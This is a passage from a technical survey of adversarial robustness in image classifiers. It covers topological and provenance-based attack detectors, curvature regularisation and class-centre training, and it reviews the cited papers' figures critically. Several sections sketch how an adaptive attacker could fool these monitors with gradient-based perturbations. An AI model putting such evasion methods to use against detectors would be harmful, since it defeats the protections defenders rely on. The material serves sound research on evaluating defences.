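where h is the activation of u and w is the network's own weight for that connection. The absolute value gives strong suppression the same importance as strong excitation. In the small graph, A and C could be neurons in one layer that feed B and D in the next. If A has activation 3 and its connections to B and D have weights 3 and −1, the edges have weights 9 and 3. If C has activation 1 and weights −4 and 7, its edges have weights 4 and 7. D then receives −3 + 7 = 4, and a connection of weight 0.25 to E gives the last edge its weight of 1.

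### How far a diagram can move

David Cohen-Steiner, Herbert Edelsbrunner and John Harer proved the main stability theorem for persistence diagrams. For a fixed graph with two sets of edge weights, φ and φ′, it implies that

bottleneck distance ≤ max |φ(e) − φ′(e)| over all edges e

Suppose an attack lowers A's activation from 3 to 2.8. Edge A–B falls from 9 to 8.4, A–D falls to 2.8, and D–E rises to 1.05. The largest change is 0.6, so the best matching moves no point by more than 0.6. The birth of the older component moves by 0.6, and the point (7, 4) stays where it is.

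The theorem implies that slight noise in the activations cannot create a long-lived component, so such noise should cause few false alarms. But if an attacker's perturbation changes every edge weight only slightly, the diagram also hardly changes, and a defender may miss the attack even though the label has changed.

The theorem limits how much changes in edge weights can alter the diagram, but it sets no such limit for changes in pixels. In the example, a change of 0.2 in one activation changed an edge by 0.6, and a deep network can amplify a small perturbation far more than that. An adversarial image may therefore have a very different diagram from the clean original, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

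Even a large change in the weights can leave the persistence diagram unchanged. If A–B had weight 7 and C–D had weight 9, the components would swap roles and the diagram would be the same. The diagram is an invariant in the strict sense because it stays the same when the neurons of a graph exchange places. This is a drawback for a monitor, because activity along the network's "cat" pathway can produce the same diagram as activity along its "dog" pathway.

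In *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, Gebhart and Schrater (2017) gradually blended one MNIST image into another and found that the distance between the diagrams changed almost continuously. In one example, the diagram of a clean 1 looked more like that of a perturbed 1 misread as a 7 than that of a 7 misread as a 1. They also noted that entirely different parts of a network can produce similar diagrams, so they built their detectors on the neurons and edges that the points in the diagrams came from.

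### Counting strong connections in digit classifiers

Gebhart and Schrater studied a network with one convolutional and two fully connected layers. One of its weight matrices alone contains about 25.7 million connections, so they kept only the strongest 1% in each layer. They then computed the components and kept those whose lifetime exceeded a threshold λ. For each image, this gives a persistent subgraph, a small part of the network that responds strongly to that image.

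They built four detectors from these subgraphs. One compares the active neurons with those typical of each digit and rejects the image if the best match differs from the network's label. The others look for unusual values of the average match with all ten digits, the average edge weight, or the number of edges. For the tests, they took 50 digits and used Carlini and Wagner's attack to push each one towards all nine wrong labels. They did this at confidence settings of 0 and 20, and mixed each set of 450 adversarial images with 450 clean ones. The best accuracy of each detector was:

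| Property checked | Confidence 0 | Confidence 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-matching digit | 86.4% | 92.5% |
| Average match | 88.5% | 93.8% |
| Average edge weight | 93.1% | 95.0% |
| Number of edges | 96.9% | 98.4% |

Adversarial images produced subgraphs with many more edges than clean images did. The edge-counting detector missed 10 of the 450 low-confidence adversarial images and wrongly rejected 18 clean ones. In the high-confidence test, it missed none and wrongly rejected 14. High-confidence attacks, which had defeated the LID detector, were therefore easier for this detector to catch than low-confidence ones.

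The edge count separated the images only at a particular lifetime threshold. At λ = 0.1 it missed 10 low-confidence images, but at λ = 0.05 it missed 158. Gebhart and Schrater also used a different cut-off for each confidence setting. A defender would have to choose both values without knowing which attack to expect, so the best figures are probably optimistic. For this experiment, Gebhart and Schrater report no AUC and no comparison with other detectors.

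No attack in the experiment targeted the topology. Gebhart and Schrater wrote that they could not envision a white-box attack that would greatly affect their detectors, because the detectors are so closely tied to features of the input. But the number of edges depends on activations, which an attacker can change by altering the image. Although the count changes in jumps, an attacker could try BPDA to get a usable gradient.

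In *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019) later trained a support vector machine, a fairly simple classifier, to recognise an image's class from its persistent subgraph alone. When given subgraphs from images that had fooled the original network, the classifier recovered the true class for 70.3% and 83.4% of them on two MNIST networks, and for 80.3% and 73.3% on two networks for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

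Gebhart and colleagues conclude that an attack mostly alters the pathways that the original image activates, and does not build up those of the wrong class. This fits the 2017 example of the perturbed 1. However, both of their attacks make small changes, so it is not surprising that much of the original activity survived. The attacks also did not target the support vector machine, which is a second classifier. An attacker who targeted both the network and the support vector machine could look for a perturbation that changes the strong pathways as well as the label.

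### Connections that training barely changed

Large neural networks have far more connections than they need, and designers can often remove most of them after training without losing accuracy. In *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022) suggest that information from clean images travels along a few well-trained connections, while information from adversarial images also travels along the neglected ones.

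They call a connection under-optimised if its weight grew little during training, as measured by

|w after training| − |w before training|

One detection method keeps only the network edges with the lowest values, from 2.5% of them in a small MNIST network to 30% in selected layers of a CIFAR-10 network. The choice of edges depends only on the network, so every image has the same edges with different weights. For each image, the method computes the persistence diagram of these edges and compares it with the diagrams of clean images, using a Wasserstein-type distance. A one-class support vector machine, trained only on clean images, learns which diagrams are normal.

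Goibert and colleagues tested the detector on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. The attacks were PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the Boundary attack, which needs only the network's final label. The topological detector had a higher AUC than detectors based on LID and Mahalanobis distance in every setting except CIFAR-10, where the results were similar. Against PGD on SVHN, at ε = 0.01, the AUCs were:

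| Detector | Trained on clean images only | Also trained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence diagram | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| LID | 77.6% | 83.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.2% | 77.2% |

The topological detector gained least from training on attacked images, which is encouraging because a defender cannot know every future attack. Unlike the other two detectors, it also performed almost the same on adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-100, it did better than LID against PGD, but neither could usefully distinguish clean images from adversarial ones under the other two attacks. That experiment also adapted the detector's settings to each attack, so the defender again knew more than a real one would.

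On the two easiest datasets, a detector that only counted the points in the diagram did as well as one that used their positions, but on CIFAR-10 the positions mattered.

Goibert and colleagues describe persistence diagrams as stable under random noise but not under adversarial noise. They illustrate their approach with a ring of data points, where a single misplaced point creates an abnormal feature in the diagram. However, the stability theorem applies to both random and deliberate changes. The misplaced point can create a long-lived feature only if it lies far from the rest of the ring, and an attacker trying to escape detection would have no reason to put it there.

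Goibert and colleagues also take their results on the Boundary attack as evidence that none of the three detectors relies on hidden gradients. That attack uses no gradients, but it also doesn't target the detector. Athalye and colleagues had already evaded LID, one of the three detectors, after an attack that included LID's score got stuck. Goibert and colleagues did not design any of their own attacks to make the topology look normal.

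They claim more broadly that the neglected connections contribute to the network's vulnerability. They show that the gradient of an output with respect to a pixel is a sum over all active paths between them, where each path contributes the product of its weights. They argue that removing connections leaves fewer paths and should make the gradient smaller. But removing a path can also make the gradient larger, because paths can cancel. If one contributes 3 and another −3, the gradient is 0, and removing either path increases its size to 3. In their test on MNIST, removing a moderate share of the neglected connections seemed to improve accuracy under PGD, so the idea may work in practice even though the argument does not guarantee it.

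### The shape of a batch of images

Persistent homology can also describe a cloud of points, such as CLIP's embeddings of a batch of images. Each point starts as its own component. As the allowed distance grows, edges join points within that distance of each other, and a triangle fills in once all three of its sides are present. For example, four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 form a loop, which is born at distance 1. It dies at about 1.41, when the diagonals connect and triangles fill it, so its lifetime is about 0.41. Here births come at smaller distances than deaths because the procedure adds short edges first.

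Vu, Zollicoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments*, use this method to compare a cloud of image embeddings X with a cloud of text embeddings Y. One of their two measures uses total persistence, the sum of all lifetimes raised to a power α:

Pᵢ(X) = Σ (d − b)^α

The index i is 0 for components, 1 for loops, and so on, and b and d are births and deaths. The measure sums |Pᵢ(X) − Pᵢ(Y)| over every i. For example, three embeddings at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line merge at distances 1 and 2, so with α = 1 their total persistence is 3. If an attack moves the last point to 6, they merge at distances 1 and 5 and the total rises to 6.

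The other measure places a smooth bump at each point of the two diagrams and computes how much the bumps overlap. Vu and colleagues call both measures losses that capture differences in topology, but a larger overlap can also mean that the diagrams are more alike, so a rise in this measure does not by itself indicate whether they have become more or less similar. Even comparing a diagram with itself gives a positive value.

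Vu and colleagues tested how attacks change the measures by replacing the clean images in each batch, one by one, with adversarial versions that had changed the model's prediction. They used five versions of CLIP and three of BLIP, a similar model, with perturbations of 4/255. The total-persistence measure rose steadily with the share of adversarial images in nearly every experiment. The overlap measure rose for CLIP on CIFAR-10 and BLIP on ImageNet but fell for CLIP on ImageNet. Replacing text prompts with adversarial ones also changed both measures steadily for three versions of CLIP tested on ImageNet.

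Their explanation is that an attack only needs to change which class scores highest, so it does not reproduce the tight cluster that genuine members of the new class form. The adversarial points are more scattered, which gives them longer lifetimes. In a simulation, the researchers varied how tightly points clustered, and the results support the link between scatter and lifetime.

To detect attacks, Vu and colleagues calculate how much each image contributes to the topological measures and add these contributions to a maximum mean discrepancy test, which compares the distribution of a batch with that of clean data. In their main examples, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under AutoAttack, this made the test better at detecting batches containing adversarial images while keeping the false alarm rate at around 5%.

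A test on batches suits a service that receives many adversarial images at once, but it is less useful against an attacker who needs only one image to succeed, because one scattered point among 1,000 has little effect on the total. In principle, an attacker could avoid the scattering by matching each image's embedding to that of a clean image from the wrong class, as he might against GeoDetect. The images would then land inside the new cluster, and the batch would have the topology of ordinary data. An attacker could also reduce each image's contribution by using the same gradients that Vu and colleagues use to measure it.

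### Persistence as part of an attack

An attacker can use gradient descent on a persistence diagram, even though its number of points can change, because each coordinate usually comes from one particular edge. In the small graph, {C, D} dies at 4, which is the weight of edge B–C. Raising that weight by 0.1 raises the death by 0.1, so the attacker can backpropagate from the diagram through the edge weights to the input. The gradient remains valid until two weights swap order.

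Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Topo-ADV*, put this into practice against point-cloud classifiers. They convert the diagram of a cloud P into a vector φ(P), in which long-lived features count for more. The attack then moves the points by gradient descent to minimise

λ₁L_class + λ₂L_topology + λ₃L_geometry

The first term reduces the lead of the correct class. The topological term includes the squared distance between φ for the clean cloud and φ for the perturbed cloud. It also includes a part that first shortens the longest lifetimes and later lengthens them. The geometric term penalises visible changes to the object's surface.

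The attack fooled two classifiers, PointNet and DGCNN, on almost every object:

| Dataset | PointNet | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 (computer-made objects) | 99.86% | 100% |
| ShapeNet Part (computer-made objects) | 100% | 100% |
| ScanObjectNN (scans of real objects) | 100% | 100% |

Nampoothiry and colleagues' test with parts of the attack removed casts doubt on their conclusion from these results that topology is a new weak point of such classifiers. Against PointNet on ModelNet40, the classification term alone succeeded 99.19% of the time, compared with 99.09% when the topological term was added and 99.86% for the complete attack. The topological term did not help to fool the classifier in this comparison, the only one that isolates it. It also had a weight of 0.001, compared with 10 for the classification term. Several older attacks without any topological term succeeded on all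 the ModelNet40 objects.

As printed, the formula also pulls the perturbed cloud's topology back towards the original, because the attack minimises the total and the distance between the two φ vectors enters it with a positive sign. Nampoothiry and colleagues say this distance should push the cloud away from the clean topology. They report a large change in the persistence entropy of enclosed cavities, which measures how evenly the cavities' lifetimes are spread. But they give no matching figure for an attack without the topological term, so the change may simply come from moving the points.

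The printed formula is close to what an attacker would need against a topological monitor. The attacker would minimise both the classification loss for a wrong label and the distance between the input's diagram and the diagram of a clean example from the wrong class. *Topo-ADV* shows that computing the necessary gradients is practical, since each attack took about 8 seconds on a laptop. Activation graphs can have hundreds of thousands of edges, but tracking only their components requires little more than sorting those edges.

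The search might still fail. The gradient applies only while the order of the edges stays the same, and a similar limit may have stalled the search against LID in 2018. *Topo-ADV* attacked classifiers, not detectors, so it does not prove that any topological detector fails, but it removes the main reason for thinking that attackers cannot manipulate topology.

### Regular routes from layer to layer

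A monitor can also learn normal activation pathways directly from clean images. An early example is NIC (neural-network invariant checking), which Shiqing Ma, Yingqi Liu and colleagues published in 2019. It checks two regularities, both invariants in the loose sense. The value invariant describes the activations that clean images usually produce at a given layer, and the provenance invariant describes how activity at one layer usually leads to activity at the next.

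For the value invariants, NIC trains a one-class model on the clean activations at each layer. The model learns a boundary around them and treats anything outside it as abnormal, so training requires no adversarial images. For the provenance invariants, comparing the full activations of two layers would take a lot of computation, so NIC adds a small classifier to each layer that predicts the label from that layer's activations. Another one-class model then learns which pairs of predictions occur in neighbouring layers. NIC combines the scores from all these models to decide whether to reject an image.

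Suppose the guess for an image is "cat" with probability 0.9 at one layer and "dog" with probability 0.9 at the next. Each guess is normal by itself, because many clean images of cats and dogs produce it. But such a sudden switch is rare among clean images, so the provenance check can reject an image that passes both value checks.

A normal activation pathway is harder to fake than a normal set of logits. An attacker who exactly copies the activations of a clean dog image at one layer also copies them at every later layer, because the rest of the network computes the same thing from them. But activations in the earlier layers may still resemble those of a cat image, so the attacker would need to spread the change from cat to dog over several layers to keep any single step from looking unusual. The small classifiers and the one-class models have usable gradients, so the attacker can search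 for a perturbation that does this. Whether one exists within the perturbation budget probably depends on the network.

### Provenance graphs in NeuroTrace

Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroTrace*, argue that NIC's small classifiers only approximate the flow of information and may add redundancy that makes detection harder. Their system records the flow as a graph. Each node is a neuron or a channel (one feature map of a convolutional layer) and carries the average, length and sparsity of its activations. The system drops nodes with weak activity. Edges connect each node to the nodes it feeds, and carry values computed from the network's weights. A graph neural network, which combines information from neighbouring nodes, then classifies the whole graph as clean or adversarial.

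Unlike NIC, NeuroTrace trains on adversarial examples as well as clean ones, so it learns how particular attacks differ from clean data. It does not compute persistence. Ben Hmida and colleagues tested it on a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network with three attacks that used the network's gradients (FGSM, PGD and a version of Auto-PGD) and three black-box attacks. Detectors trained separately for each attack had AUCs of 99.45% to 99.98% and caught between 89% and 99% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 1%. A single detector trained on all six attacks was at least 99.75% accurate on each.

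Detecting attacks that the detector has not seen in training is a harder test. A detector trained on black-box attacks was 100% accurate on FGSM and Auto-PGD and 96.67% accurate on PGD. One trained on the gradient attacks was 98.33% accurate on each of the black-box attacks. Ben Hmida and colleagues call this their strongest evidence that different attacks disturb the network in similar ways.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. The reported accuracies, precisions and detection rates are all consistent with a test set of only 30 clean and 30 adversarial images. On a set that small, an accuracy of 98.33% means one mistake, and the detection rate at 1% false positives is the rate at zero false positives. The other tests used 200 clean and 200 adversarial images for each attack.

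The perturbations were also very large, with an ℓ∞ budget of up to 0.3, about ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. A change of 0.3 is easy to see in a colour photograph, and a detector that looked only at the pixels might recognise many of these images. The LID detector's training set included randomly noisy images, but Ben Hmida and colleagues did not include any in theirs. Their detector may have learned to recognise heavily altered pictures in general, which would also explain why it transferred so well between attacks.

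Ben Hmida and colleagues compare NeuroTrace with one other detector, CIGA, which also represents network activity as a graph. NeuroTrace detected 99.75% of PGD images and CIGA 90.09%. However, NeuroTrace was trained on adversarial examples, while CIGA uses one-class models of clean data. A comparison with LID or NIC would have shown more clearly whether the graph justifies the extra computation. Extracting a graph took a measured 16 to 21 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, although the paper earlier estimates 15 to 25 milliseconds. The researchers recommend the current system mainly for offline investigation.

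NeuroTrace also perfectly separated clean files from adversarial ones in two tests on malware classifiers, each using one attack. However, the results table lists a detection rate of 0% at 1% false positives for both tests, which is impossible if the separation is perfect. Ben Hmida and colleagues attribute this to how that measure behaves when scores are almost completely separated, and advise readers to rely on the other figures.

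Ben Hmida and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an adaptive attack, and call testing one a crucial next step. Such an attack would add the graph classifier's output to the objective and use a smooth approximation wherever the system drops weak nodes. Until someone tries this at an ordinary budget, the high detection rates apply only to attackers who do not know the monitor exists.

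## Training for flat boundaries and well-separated classes

The monitors described so far check for signs of an attack without changing the network. Training can instead give the network a geometry that should make attacks harder. Some methods flatten the loss around each image, while others gather the features of each class into a compact cluster, far from those of other classes.

### How much noise a label withstands

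A simple way to examine the boundary near an image is to add random noise and see how often the label changes. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, call an image (γ, σ)-stable if at least a fraction γ of its noisy copies keep its label, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel. The γ-persistence of an image is the noise level up to which this holds:

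σ*(x) = the largest s such that x is (γ, σ)-stable for every σ < s

They mostly use γ = 0.7 and find the value by repeatedly narrowing a range of noise levels.

Persistence depends on the shape of the boundary as well as its distance. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance d, the 0.7-persistence is about 1.9d, because only noise perpendicular to the boundary matters. If an adversarial CIFAR-10 image instead sits at the centre of a ball of misclassified points with radius d, noise in all 3,072 dimensions matters. This noise moves the image by about 55σ, so the image leaves the ball unless σ is below about d/56. The distance to the boundary is the same in both cases, but persistence is about 100 times lower when the boundary is the surface of the ball.

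Bell and colleagues compared clean and adversarial images on several networks. The MNIST attack was L-BFGS, an early method that searches for a small perturbation leading to a chosen label. The ImageNet figures come from pictures of goldfinches, which several attacks pushed towards 28 randomly chosen classes. The average 0.7-persistence was:

| Dataset and network | Clean | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
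| MNIST, one layer, strongest regularisation | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 200 neurons | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4 channels | 0.35 | 0.027 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 512 channels | 0.79 | 0.093 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

Adversarial images were less persistent on the larger networks but more persistent on the smallest, which had one layer. A one-layer network has essentially flat boundaries, and the attack had to change images by an average ℓ2 distance of about 7.8, which left them deep inside the new class. Bell (2024) notes in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* that heavier regularisation forces any adversarial image to be very stable.

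Low persistence alone is weak evidence that the boundary is curved. On the 512-channel network, a flat boundary 0.05 away would also give a persistence of 0.093, and attacks designed to find small perturbations tend to stop close to the boundary. Bell and colleagues found better evidence by measuring persistence along the straight line between a goldfinch picture and an adversarial version that the network labels as an indigo bunting. If the boundary were flat, persistence would fall to zero at the boundary and recover at the same rate on the other side. Instead, it dropped suddenly, and they concluded that the boundary curves in favour of the original class.

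The ImageNet values for clean pictures are surprisingly low. The average attack on VGG16 changed each pixel by about 0.0154. If the ImageNet values use the same scale, random noise slightly smaller than the attack changed 30% of labels.

As a detector, persistence would resemble the noise test of Roth and colleagues, which adaptive attacks defeated. Persistence might be easier to evade, because it counts only labels and would not detect an unusually large lead for the wrong class. An attacker could make the wrong label persist by optimizing the average loss over noisy copies of the input.

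### Flattening the loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured how adversarial training changes the curvature of the loss around an image. They used the eigenvalues of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. A large eigenvalue means that the gradient changes quickly in the corresponding direction. Training an existing CIFAR-10 network on adversarial images for 20 more epochs greatly reduced these eigenvalues.

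The extra training also removed most of the advantage of multi-step attacks. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. The retrained network kept 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. When the loss is nearly linear within the budget, its gradient stays close to the gradient at the original image, so later steps add little.

To explain why flatness should help, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximated the loss near an image by a quadratic function. Let g be the gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of H, and c the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes. The shortest successful perturbation r then satisfies

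‖r‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the bound approaches 1 as the curvature ν goes to zero. It falls to 0.5 at ν = 4 and 0.25 at ν = 24. The bound is exact if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after. The true loss is not quadratic, so the bound is not a certificate.

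Low curvature alone is also not enough, since the bound for a loss with zero curvature is c/‖g‖, which is small when the gradient is steep. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier had a flat boundary, yet FGSM fooled it on almost every image.

Computing the full Hessian for every training image would take too long, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalise the change in the gradient along one direction. Their method, CURE, minimises

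ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

where z is the FGSM direction scaled to length 1, h is a step size, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the gradient along a line is 2 at x and 5 at x + hz, the penalty before weighting is 9. If it is 5 at both points, the penalty is zero, even though the loss is steeper at x.

They set h to 1.5, which changes each CIFAR-10 pixel value by about 0.027. This change would be negligible on the 0 to 255 scale they state. They probably used a scale of 0 to 1 instead, because the change is then about 7 brightness levels, close to the attack budget of 8.

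The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255:

| Training | Clean, 18-layer network | Clean, wide network | PGD, 18-layer network | PGD, wide network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

CURE recovered most of the robustness of adversarial training without training on attacked images. It needs two gradient computations per training step, against around ten for adversarial training, and runs for 20 epochs on an existing network. On SVHN at 12/255, accuracy under PGD was 28.4% with CURE and 33% with adversarial training. CURE did worse in every case, though Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the results comparable.

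They also argue that lower curvature causes the robustness and is not a side effect of adversarial training. The experiment supports this, since CURE penalises changes in the gradient directly. But they tracked only curvature and accuracy during training, not the size of the gradient, which also appears in their bound. A smaller gradient may account for part of the gain in robustness.

The robustness does not seem to result from the attack getting stuck. Increasing PGD to 100 steps lowered the wide network's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs. The tests predate AutoAttack, which *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced. Counting an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under both PGD and SPSA could have given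 an accuracy below 41.1%.

Later work has combined low curvature with other methods. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) addresses robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls as adversarial training continues. Low-curvature activation functions largely prevented the fall, although earlier research had found that standard regularisation could not.

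A proven upper limit on curvature can also help to produce a certificate. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives such a limit for a whole network from limits on its layers. If no layer can increase ℓ2 distances, the network's limit is the sum of the layers' limits. For example, layers with limits of 1, 1 and 2 give a network limit of 4. With a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 1, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can then change the label. This is the same number as in the quadratic example, but it doesn't depend on an approximation. The paper also proposes training networks to have larger certified radii or a smaller curvature limit for the whole network.

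Bell and colleagues used training to control the gradient's direction rather than its rate of change. They projected MNIST onto 28 principal components, so they knew which low-dimensional surface the images occupied. They added a penalty that grows with the share of the gradient pointing off this surface. For example, if the surface runs along the first coordinate and a linear margin of 1.5 has gradient (3, 4), the shortest perturbation that overcomes the margin has length 1.5/5 = 0.3. Removing the off-surface part of the gradient leaves (3, 0), which raises that length to 1.5/3 = 0.5.

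Training with this penalty reportedly made small networks more robust. However, the penalty depends only on the gradient's direction, so a network can satisfy it and still have a very steep gradient along the surface. For photographs, the designer would also have to estimate the surface.

### Preset centres for each class

Ordinary training rewards a network for increasing the lead of the correct class, without fixing where the features should end up. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, give every class a fixed target in feature space. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss is

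L = ½‖z − μ_y‖²

where z is the image's feature vector and μ_y is the centre for its true class y. They choose the centres before training, giving them equal lengths and making the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. With ten centres of length 10, any two are about 96 degrees and 14.9 units apart. The features of a perfectly trained image must therefore move about 7.5 units before another centre is closer.

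Pang and colleagues argue that compact groups improve robustness because each image has more training examples near it in feature space. But packing the features more tightly adds no training images. The loss also does not limit how far a small change in pixels can move the features. If a perturbation of length 0.1 can move the features by 10 units, a gap of 7.5 units offers little protection.

They tested a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 50-step PGD at 8/255. For networks trained with the new loss, they adapted PGD to attack that loss directly:

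| Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | 3.6% |
| Cross-entropy with learned centres | 92.8% | 4.3% |
| Preset centres, random directions | 92.3% | 18.4% |
| Preset centres, widest spacing | 92.7% | 24.8% |
| Adversarial training, cross-entropy | 80.9% | 53.9% |
| Adversarial training, widest spacing | 81.8% | 55.0% |

The preset centres appeared to give substantial robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy. They added only 1.1 points when combined with adversarial training. The gain was 5.7 points when the training attack targeted specific wrong labels, but that version of adversarial training was weaker to begin with.

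At 16/255, the targeted attack, which aimed for a particular wrong label, reduced accuracy to 13.4%, while the untargeted attack, which could cause any error, reduced it only to 17.5%. Causing any error is easier than causing a particular one, so this result suggests that the untargeted attack's search was poor. That attack maximised the distance between z and the correct centre, but this distance can grow without changing the label. For example, the point 3μ_y is 20 units from μ_y and nearly 33 from every other centre, so the network still labels it correctly.

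Pang and colleagues took their SPSA results as evidence that the defence did not hide gradients. Accuracy under this attack fell from 57% to 37%, closer to the PGD result, as they used more samples to estimate each gradient. But both attacks could still miss adversarial images.

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented this defence, one of thirteen in their study. They say it failed for a reason similar to why the activation function designed to make gradients useless failed: the gradient describes the loss only in a tiny region around each point and does not point towards adversarial images farther away. The case illustrates two of their general recommendations, to choose an objective that makes the attack easier and to try other ways of optimising it. Small changes in pixels could still move features to the wrong class despite the wide spacing between the centres.

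### Training the geometry layer by layer

*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* applies a geometric target to every hidden layer, not only the final features. The method trains one layer at a time and then freezes it before moving to the next. Each layer minimises

L = |d_F/d_B − α| + βL_CE

Here d_F is the average squared distance between features of images from different classes, and d_B is the average for images from the same class. L_CE is the cross-entropy loss of a temporary linear classifier with fixed random weights, and β scales this loss. Since the penalty is an absolute difference, it discourages too much separation as well as too little.

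The target ratio α is only slightly above 1, but in many dimensions a ratio of 1.1 can mean a wide gap between classes. Suppose two classes in 1,000 dimensions each have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The average squared distance between two points in the same class is then 2,000. With a ratio of 1.1, the average squared distance between points in different classes is 2,200, so the squared distance between the class centres is 200. The centres are therefore about 14 standard deviations apart.

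The main experiments used a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on MNIST and on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. Over ten runs, the network was about as accurate on clean images as one trained in the usual way, but its accuracy fell more slowly as FGSM attacks or Gaussian noise grew stronger. Classifiers applied to the deeper layers were the most robust.

The researchers link this to smoother features. The variance of the features fell faster across the smallest principal components than it did in the ordinary network, so less of the variance lay in directions where nearby images might get very different features.

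These results are a weak test of robustness. FGSM takes only one step, and an undefended network tested by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but almost none under PGD. Gaussian noise is weaker still because it is not chosen to cause errors. The method could be tested with PGD without any new technique, since the trained network is an ordinary chain of differentiable layers. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so an ε of 0.15 corresponds to 0.075 on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

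### Feature displacement and accuracy

Ismalej and colleagues seemed to find that perturbations moved the features of robust networks more, whereas they should move them less if a chosen feature geometry makes a network robust. They studied 48 small MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers and trained on only 1,000 images. Each defended network was trained at one of five perturbation budgets, which ranged from 2/255 to 32/255 for FGSM.

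The networks trained on the weaker variant of FGSM, which Ismalej and colleagues call the ℓ∞ attack, lost the least accuracy to their own training attack, but their features moved the most of any defended group. At 16/255, the average displacement across all three attacks was 0.153 times the typical distance between clean images. The clean original remained among the perturbed image's ten nearest clean neighbours only 55% of the time.

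The comparison is misleading because the "ℓ∞" attack is much weaker than FGSM at the same ε. At 8/255, the "ℓ∞" attack lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 5.5 points, while FGSM lowered it by 23.2. The "ℓ∞" perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 0.163, about a quarter of FGSM's 0.666. Networks trained on the "ℓ∞" attack were therefore both trained and tested on easier examples.

Ismalej and colleagues' full results make a fairer comparison possible. The table gives the percentage points of accuracy lost at the second-largest budget, which is 16/255 for FGSM and the "ℓ∞" attack:

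| Attack used in training | Lost to FGSM | Lost to ℓ2 attack | Lost to "ℓ∞" attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 46.4 | 12.7 |
| FGSM | 18.6 | 23.9 | 4.1 |
| ℓ2 | 23.1 | 22.0 | 5.0 |
| "ℓ∞" | 37.8 | 32.0 | 8.9 |

When every network is tested with the same attack, the "ℓ∞" networks do worst of the defended networks in each column. The same holds at every budget except the smallest, where the differences are tiny. In this comparison, they are the least robust of the defended networks by both accuracy and displacement. They do best when each defended network is tested against the attack used to train it, losing 8.9 points compared with 18.6 and 22.0 for the others.

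Displacement is still a poor substitute for robust accuracy. The reported distances come from a three-dimensional map of the features, which distorts how close the images are. For the undefended networks under FGSM at 16/255, the clean original was among the perturbed image's ten nearest neighbours in 24.7% of cases on the map, but in 87.4% of cases in the original 64-dimensional features. The networks classified only 29.6% of the perturbed images correctly, so more than half got the wrong label while staying close to their clean originals. A move in feature space changes the predicted label only if it crosses a class boundary, which depends on the direction of the move and the distance to the boundary as well as the length of the move.

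## What can be proved from the geometry of the data

The robustness figures for trained networks are measured against particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower any of them. A theorem can cover every perturbation up to a given size, but only for data and classifiers that meet its assumptions. Some theorems guarantee robustness, while others prove that most inputs must lie close to a misclassified one.

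### A feature built from neighbouring points

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) asks whether a dataset has any robust features, regardless of its labels. A feature assigns a number to each data point, and it is robust if those numbers change little when an attacker moves the points. A constant feature would be perfectly robust but useless, so the paper requires the numbers to average to zero and their squares to sum to 1.

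They link any two points whose distance is at most a threshold T. The Laplacian of this graph is the matrix L = D − A, where A has a 1 for every linked pair and D lists how many links each point has. For any assignment of values v to the points,

vᵀLv = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)² over all linked pairs

which is small when linked points have similar values. The second eigenvector of L is the assignment that makes this sum smallest while meeting the two requirements, and the second eigenvalue, λ₂, is the sum it achieves. Each point's entry in the eigenvector is its feature.

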